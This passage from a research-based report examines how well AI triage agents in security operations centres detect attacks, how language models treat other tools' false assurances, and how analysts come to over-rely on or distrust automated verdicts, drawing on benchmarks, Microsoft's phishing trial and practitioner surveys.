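A second simulated attack, which included password cracking and data theft, gives more reason for confidence. Only 20 of its 337 alerts were real. With the same instructions, AIDA caught 19 of them and wrongly escalated two others. Its performance also depended on the model. AIDA reached an F1 of 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, but 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B, which is older and similar in size. The researchers didn't run the five general designs on newer models, so the 40.4% figure may not apply to agents in use today.

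In *CORTEX* (2025), Wei, Tay and colleagues tested specialised agents that divided the work on alerts from real SOCs, following a set procedure for each kind of alert. The agents had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. They took about two and a half minutes per alert, while the single agent took 45 seconds.

### Why SIR-Bench gives a different picture

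Amazon Web Services reports far better detection for its own agent. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, took 129 patterns from the company's incident records and replayed variations of them in test cloud accounts, making 794 cases. The agent correctly identified 97.1% of the 475 attacks and rejected 73.4% of the 319 false alarms. The paper's corresponding figures for typical human analysts, 85% to 90% and 70% to 80%, are estimates from SOC records, not results on the same cases.

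The two tests reward different behaviour. The Amazon agent escalated 27% of harmless cases, and the team's combined score gives detection nine times the weight of rejecting false alarms. The general designs in ALERT-BENCH rarely escalated harmless alerts, at least before self-review, but they missed attacks as a result. At the Amazon agent's false-alarm rate, the 1,022 harmless alerts in ALERT-BENCH would have produced about 270 false alarms.

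Escalating in doubt also produces fewer false alarms when most cases are attacks. In SIR-Bench, 60% of cases were attacks, so about 84% of the agent's escalations were correct. If only 1% of alerts were real attacks, fewer than 4% of the same agent's escalations would be correct.

Evidence was easier to find in SIR-Bench, too. The Amazon team played out complete incidents and had security engineers review each generated variation, who rejected about 15% as unrealistic or leaving too little evidence. ALERT-BENCH often starts from a single failed web request, and the agent has to guess which search will reveal the rest of the scan. The agent also struggled in SIR-Bench where evidence was scarce. Its logs covered actions in the cloud account but not programs running inside a machine, and it rejected only 48% of false alarms about malicious files.

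A third test supports this explanation. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave models the relevant logs instead of making them search. In the alert-triage part that used a public log collection, all five models flagged all five attacks, but they also flagged between 8% and 80% of the harmless log segments. The detection rate is uncertain with so few attacks, but the results suggest that models miss attacks mainly when they fail to find the evidence, and raise false alarms when they read a lot of unusual but harmless activity.

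### Trusting another tool's assurance

Some of an agent's evidence is other tools' conclusions, such as an antivirus product's verdict that a file is clean. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied how language models treat such conclusions when looking for security flaws in code. They gave the models notes from an automatic code analyser and replaced some of them with false assurances, which claimed that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms, which claimed that an existing check was missing.

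False assurances made several models miss more flaws. One model from the Chinese company DeepSeek found 75% of the flaws in a set of 83 functions when the notes were true, but 64% when they gave false assurances about the same code. Four of seven other models lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations that Liu and Gao tested. The DeepSeek model even got better at clearing safe code, rising from 67% to 79%, because the alarm led it to look for the safety check and find it. It disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. Two models, Qwen-plus and Kimi K2.6, did not show this gap.

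When Liu and Gao asked the DeepSeek model to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, almost the same share as for false alarms. But in an ordinary audit, it tended to repeat the assurance as fact and move on.

This was a study of code, and nobody has yet run the same experiment on alerts. If triage agents behave the same way, they will tend to accept early "clean" verdicts on new files, which are among the least dependable verdicts that SOC tools produce. The attacks they dismiss may then enter the next detector's training data as benign.

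Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help. One rewording raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code, but the gain shrank to 8 points on new code and was no longer statistically significant. Using two calls to the model worked better. The first checked every claim against the code, and the second made the decision with the refuted claims marked as false. On 300 new pairs of flawed and repaired functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. The gain for Qwen-plus was half as large and could have been chance. This method doubles the number of calls and works only if the agent can check the claim against something other than the tool that made it.

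## How analysts come to trust or distrust automated detection

In Liu and Gao's study, language models tended to accept a code analyser's result when it wrongly reported that a program was safe. Analysts are tempted to do the same whenever a detector or triage agent clears an alert, because they don't have time to check everything. They repeat the tool's mistakes if they trust it too much, but they also need to trust it enough to avoid doing work it could have done.

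### Calibrated trust, over-reliance and disuse

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust influences behaviour but does not determine it. An analyst with a long queue may follow a tool she distrusts, and she may ignore one she trusts if it takes too long to start.

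An analyst's trust is calibrated when it matches what the tool can do. This is separate from the calibration of confidence scores. Over-reliance is when analysts accept an automated verdict that their own check would have overturned. Disuse is when they ignore or switch off a tool that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley described both in a 1997 review of automation in general, where they called over-reliance "misuse".

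Lee and See give examples of too much and too little trust in automation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Trust should also vary with the task, a property Lee and See call functional specificity. Amazon's triage agent, for example, was much worse at rejecting false alarms about malicious files than false alarms in general. An analyst whose trust was specific would scrutinize its escalations of file alerts more than its other escalations.

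### False alarms and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They add that designers often set the balance between false alarms and missed events without considering how rare the event is. In the earlier base-rate example, about 1% of alerts were real, so analysts using that detector would soon expect alerts to be false.

*99% False Positives*, a 2022 study by Bushra Alahmadi and others from before language-model agents were common, used interviews with SOC staff to document the consequences of poor alerts. Citing this study, Ndichu and colleagues list three ways analysts cope when they get too many such alerts: they suppress whole groups of them, skim the queue by severity, and rely too heavily on the tool's severity scores. Too many poor alerts can therefore lead analysts both to ignore alerts and to trust the scores too much.

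Interview studies differ on how much false alarms matter. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which SOC staff did not see false alarms as a primary problem and complained more about how their organisations were run.

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested the effect of false alarm rates on 51 volunteers at a US university, recruited largely through computing courses and mailing lists. Each judged 50 alerts about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. Nobody told the volunteers how reliable the detector was or whether their decisions were right. The table gives the median result for each group.

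| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks that the volunteer escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were real (precision) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions overall | 74% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Layman and Roden conclude that a lower false-alarm rate would greatly improve analysts' accuracy. But most of the fall in precision follows arithmetically from the larger share of false alarms. Someone who escalates 83% of real attacks and 21% of false alarms has a precision of 80% when half of the alerts are real. At the same escalation rates, precision is 39% when only seven of 50 alerts are real. The two groups of volunteers made about the same share of correct decisions, so their judgement was about equally good.

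Both groups judged the same number of alerts, but the group with more false alerts took about 40% longer. This extra time is a better measure of harm. Layman and Roden suggest that volunteers in the slower group saw too few real attacks to learn quickly what one looks like, or spent more effort verifying each alert.

Layman and Roden found no statistically significant drop in the share of attacks caught. The group average did fall from 78% to 69%, and an experiment with 51 people could easily miss a real effect of that size. Each session lasted about an hour, too short to reproduce the fatigue that builds up over months in a SOC. In a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, which Layman and Roden discuss, people became worse at spotting malicious emails when 99% of the emails were harmless, and many SOCs work with similar proportions.

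Layman and Roden also summarise laboratory studies of other kinds of alarm. People who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to about that share of alarms. This wastes most of the alarm's value, because if 25 of 100 alarms are real and an operator responds to 25 at random, he will catch about six real events. When people had no way to check an alarm, they tended to respond to all of them or to none. Giving analysts the evidence behind an alert can therefore matter as much as reducing the number of alerts.

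### Quiet spells and over-reliance

A false alarm gives an analyst evidence against the tool within minutes, but a missed attack usually gives none because it triggers no alert and may go undiscovered. Trust therefore falls quickly when a tool raises too many alarms and can keep rising while it misses attacks.

Suppose a triage agent closes 10,000 alerts a day, 99% of them correctly. An analyst who checks 50 of the closed alerts has a 61% chance of finding no mistakes, although the agent makes 100 that day. After several days without finding one, she has good reason to think that checking is a waste of time.

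A SOC manager described to Thurner and colleagues how people begin to trust a language model because it works for them in daily life, then skip one review at work, then another, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone having chosen that.

### Planted errors in Microsoft's trial

The best measurement of over-reliance in a SOC task comes from Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested the company's agent for triaging reports of phishing, which is the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords or install malware. Employees report suspicious emails to the SOC, and most turn out to be harmless.

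Bono recruited 167 outside security analysts and randomly assigned them to three groups. The 52 analysts in the control group received emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, and the emails the agent had flagged came first. The 59 in the "blind" group received the emails in the same order as the aware group, but did not know an agent had sorted them.

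Each analyst judged 25 emails, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, with four points for recognising a malicious email and one for a harmless email. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono planted some. In each queue he gave one malicious email a "not malicious" verdict, with an explanation suited to a harmless email of the same kind, and gave one harmless email a "malicious" verdict. As a result, 80% of the emails the agent flagged were malicious, and it flagged 80% of the malicious emails. Both figures are close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. Bono also told the aware group how accurate the agent was, including that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

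| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' decision | Saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, even though they knew that about one cleared email in 20 was malicious. The control group missed 17% of such attacks. On emails that the agent had flagged, the two groups did not differ significantly. Bono concludes that analysts do not simply approve the agent's malicious verdicts. Those who saw the verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did.

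Analysts had some reason to defer to the agent. Each queue held 19 harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared, and seeing its verdicts spared each analyst about four false alarms on them. It also led each analyst to miss an average of 0.29 more attacks. On these figures, deferring is worthwhile unless a missed attack is worse than about 14 false alarms, and many SOCs would say that it is.

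In the trial's headline result, Bono calculated that analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group if they read only the emails the agent flagged and the agent closed the rest. This figure assumes a perfect agent and the 11.8% share of malicious emails in the original sample. It falls to 5.0 with an 80% accurate agent, to 4.0 if 20% of emails are malicious, and to 3.1 if both are true. Using the blind group for comparison, Bono attributes about 83% of the gain to analysts not having to read the cleared emails, and the rest to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

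### Should the agent close the benign mail?

Bono concludes that the product should clear emails it judges benign without analyst review, as it already does. He argues that analysts who see a benign verdict mostly agree with it, so asking them to review cleared emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

In an example based on the trial's figures, 118 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious. An agent catches 80% of the malicious emails and is right about 80% of the emails it flags, so it flags 118 emails and clears 882, including 24 attacks. The table shows the estimated outcomes for the 882 cleared emails if analysts behave as they did in the trial.

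| Treatment of the 882 cleared emails | Attacks caught, of 24 | Harmless emails flagged | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent closes them | 0 | 0 | None |
| Analysts review them and see the agent's verdict | 13 | 120 | 26 hours |
| Analysts review them without the verdict | 20 | 300 | 35 hours |

(The times assume 1.8 minutes per cleared email with the verdict and 2.4 without it. Bono's paper labels these figures as seconds, but they match its total for the whole queue only if they are minutes.)

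When analysts can see the verdict, a second look at cleared emails takes about two hours for each attack it catches. Reading the 118 flagged emails would take five to six hours and find about 83 attacks, so a short-staffed team should read those first. The result also supports Bono's view that reviewing cleared emails with the verdict on display is a poor use of time.

There is still reason for someone to check these emails. If the agent closes them, all 24 attacks get through, and nobody would notice if that number rose to 50 because the phishing had changed. Bono reports no statistically significant loss of recall with the 80% accurate agent, but average recall was 70% with the agent and 79% in the control group. Adjusting for the analysts' experience reduced the gap to four points, but the trial is too small to rule out a loss of several points.

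The planted errors may also differ from real ones. Bono put the false "not malicious" verdicts on malicious emails that the agent had recognised, and the control group caught 83% of them. The emails an agent really misses are probably harder for analysts too. In that case both kinds of review would catch fewer attacks than the table suggests, and Bono's argument would be stronger.

Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The trial's strengths include random assignment, professional analysts and a published result that does not favour the product. But Microsoft chose the emails, planted the errors and calculated the effect of automatic closing, which no analyst in the trial worked under. Ndichu and colleagues classify an earlier Microsoft trial, of its Security Copilot, as vendor and preprint evidence, separate from peer-reviewed field studies with analysts.

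Alerts that are not closed automatically often get no review at all. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey in which 55% of security alerts were never investigated and only 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert. The survey came from Dropzone AI, which sells AI for this work and benefits from a large backlog. Even so, an agent that reads every email and misses a fifth of the attacks may be better than analysts who never reach half the queue.

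### What practitioners worry about

From January 2025 to April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations who worked in SOCs and had used language models. They included analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. Each person sketched an ideal workflow that included a language model, argued against the design, and then rated five risks the researchers had listed: over-reliance, hallucination (a model inventing false information), bias, model drift and leaks of sensitive data.

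Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, above hallucination. Participants mostly blamed people rather than the models, citing inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion, growing familiarity, and feeling less responsible for a decision shared with a machine. Some noted that a model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer. A few admitted that they do not always check the model's output. One security chief described how SOCs' worries had changed: "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

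Participants showed little interest in model drift. Almost all of them connected it with changing threats but thought it manageable, and one said that attacks had been largely the same for the past five to ten years. The National Cyber Security Centre's finding that AI-driven attacks mostly exploit familiar weaknesses supports his view. Participants were also asked about language models, which their teams routinely replace with newer ones. The classifiers that supply a triage agent with alerts can still degrade, and an analyst who trusts the agent may not notice that fewer alerts are reaching it.

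A majority wanted language models to lean towards false positives, so that a person makes the final decision. This reduces missed attacks as long as analysts have time to review the extra alerts. When they don't, the extra alerts recreate the conditions that led to disuse.

Nearly all the interview participants suggested retrieval, in which a model looks up the organisation's own records before it answers, but only one reported using it. Most insisted on human checks. The sample is small and mostly European, and people who volunteer to talk about language models may be unusually interested in them. The researchers recorded what practitioners believe but did not test whether those beliefs were right.

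### Eroding trust or selective trust

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), published by the security training company SANS, reports answers from 536 security and IT professionals. The share whose organisations use AI in their security strategy rose from 50% in 2025 to 78%, while the share reporting significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% to 63%. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times.

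The 78% does not describe the industry as a whole, because all 536 respondents worked for organisations that use AI or plan to. SANS (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Google and Microsoft, which sell AI security tools. SANS itself sells courses, so it stands to benefit from the report's call for more training.

More failures do not necessarily mean less trust, because as more teams use AI for more tasks, more of them will run into its mistakes even if the tools stay the same. The report has some evidence that trust is a growing concern, since transparency and trust in AI decisions replaced integration as the most common obstacle. But practitioners also moved AI into more important work. Incident investigation became the most common use, and the share who expect AI to replace existing security tools rose from 13% to 22%.

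Trust varied by task. Respondents chose the tasks in which they were confident in AI decisions made without a person:

| Task | Confident in AI without a person |
|---|---|
| Classifying threats | 49% |
| Ranking vulnerabilities by priority | 40% |
| Triage of alerts | 37% |
| Confirming that a threat is real | 30% |
| Detecting unusual behaviour | 29% |

Analysts seem to trust AI selectively rather than to have lost trust in it generally. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley says practitioners are comfortable with AI on structured problems but wary of it on new ones that depend on context. He recommends checking its output in proportion to the harm a mistake would do.

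Selective trust is not necessarily calibrated, however. Only 25% of respondents track recall, while 45% track the time and money that AI saves. A team that measures only savings cannot tell whether its trust in triage is justified. The agent designs tested in ALERT-BENCH, for example, would have saved analysts a lot of work while missing at least 40% of the attack alerts.

Adoption may also be a poor sign of trust. Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven’t reached* describes a report by Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud and Oliver Rochford of Aunoo AI, based on more than 30 vendor briefings and interviews with users. Rochford points out that analysts may see an AI summary on every alert without trusting the summaries. Many teams run a successful trial, let the AI summarise alerts, and never give it a larger role.

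Estimates of how many SOCs have adopted AI depend heavily on what counts as adoption. Chuvakin and Rochford's report cites an estimate from the research firm Gartner that 1% to 5% of the market had adopted AI agents for SOC work in 2025. In the Dropzone survey, 39% of respondents used AI in full production. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a security vendor's page about a separate survey, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

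Chuvakin and Rochford blame slow adoption on immature products, rejecting vendors' frequent explanation that customers resist change or need time to develop trust. If they are right, analysts' low confidence in the tools for some tasks is justified, and persuading them to trust the tools more would do harm. The article describes an online post by a practitioner who tested a language model on 348 known false alarms and one simulated attack. The model was 71% accurate and missed the attack. A single anonymous test proves little, but a team could run similar tests to decide how much to trust a tool.

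### Score displays that reflect the cost of a mistake

Analysts may dismiss an alert with a score of 30% because the number looks low, although a missed attack costs far more than a false alarm. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose a display that takes the two costs into account. If p is the probability that an alert is real, closing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a missed attack. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Escalation is cheaper when p is above

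t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the decision threshold t is 1/11, or about 9%. The proposed display shows a recalibrated score, a label for uncertain cases, and a recommendation based on t.

Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated three ways of deciding, using a public collection of network records. The table shows the results for one of their two detectors.

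| Escalate if | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score is at least 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Raw score is at least 70%, to imitate analysts who act only on high scores | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Recalibrated score is at least 9%, or the case is uncertain | 2,286 | 20,396 |

With the other detector, missed attacks fell from 27,400 at the 50% threshold to 77. These large gains come from the lower threshold. The simulation did not test the effect of the display, because no analyst took part and it assumes that people follow the recommendation exactly. The label for uncertain cases made no difference, because it applied to scores between 45% and 55%, all of which were already above 9%. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan a study with 40 participants.

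The test data contained tens of thousands of attacks, so a low threshold seemed to have little downside. Attacks are far rarer in a SOC, where the extra false alarms could overwhelm the analysts. The method also depends on well-calibrated scores, and drift can worsen their calibration. It does not help with an alert that a score-only attack has pushed too far down the queue for anyone to read.

Explanations are a common alternative to better scores. In Microsoft's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts and written explanations still missed nearly half of the planted attacks. One engineer whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed warned that a model can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer, which may increase misplaced trust.

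### Judging before seeing the verdict

If a visible verdict sways analysts, a SOC can hide it until they have made their own decision. The Microsoft trial indirectly supports this approach, since analysts who never saw a verdict missed 17% of the planted attacks, compared with 46% for those who saw one. The trial did not test whether analysts who decide first and then see the agent's verdict would keep a correct decision or abandon it.

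This remedy takes a lot of analysts' time. In the example of 1,000 emails, analysts working without the verdict would disagree with the agent on about 320 of the 882 emails it cleared. Somebody would have to settle all 320 disagreements, though only 20 would be attacks. Few SOCs could do that for every alert. It makes more sense for alerts on critical machines, or for a random sample large enough to estimate how often the agent is wrong.

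### Checking closed alerts

More human review does not always catch more attacks. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, model a SOC in which automated tools act on every flagged alert unless an analyst reviews it first and dismisses it. The share of attacks stopped is

D × [r × h + (1 − r)],

where D is the share of attacks that the detectors flag, r is the share of flagged alerts that analysts review, and h is the share of real attacks that analysts recognise. With D at 98.4% and h at 90%, reviewing 12% of flagged alerts stops 97.1% of attacks, and reviewing all of them stops only 88.5%. Full review also cuts the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%.

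The numbers are invented for illustration, and the model assumes that automated action always works, but the logic applies to any SOC. Analysts who review flagged alerts can remove false alarms or mistakenly dismiss real attacks, but they cannot add detections. To do that, they have to look at alerts the tool has closed or events it never flagged.

A small random sample of closed alerts can reveal a serious failure. If analysts thoroughly examine 300 randomly chosen closed alerts and find no attack, they can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of all closed alerts. This check is useful for phishing reports, where an agent with 80% recall would leave attacks in 2.7% of the emails it cleared. It is much less useful for network alerts, because a SOC that closes 10,000 a day could still be closing up to 100 attacks a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about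 30,000 checks.

An easier way to measure recall is to plant known attacks in the queue, much as Bono planted errors to test analysts. If a SOC runs 50 realistic attacks and the agent closes ten, the agent's recall on such attacks is about 80%. Planted cases may also keep reviewers in practice. In a 2012 experiment by Dutt and others, summarised by Layman and Roden, people who trained on alerts of which 52% were real later caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than people who trained on alerts of which 12% were real. But a SOC can plant only attacks it already knows about, so these tests give little evidence about how well the agent detects novel threats.

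Most teams rely on other checks. In the SANS survey, 52% hold periodic reviews and 49% study incidents afterwards, though incident studies cover only the attacks that somebody found. The 41% who run AI alongside their older tools can compare the two continuously, although both may miss the same attack. Each mistake a team confirms also supplies a corrected label for training the next detector, and Miller and colleagues' simulation suggests that even a few corrections a day are useful.
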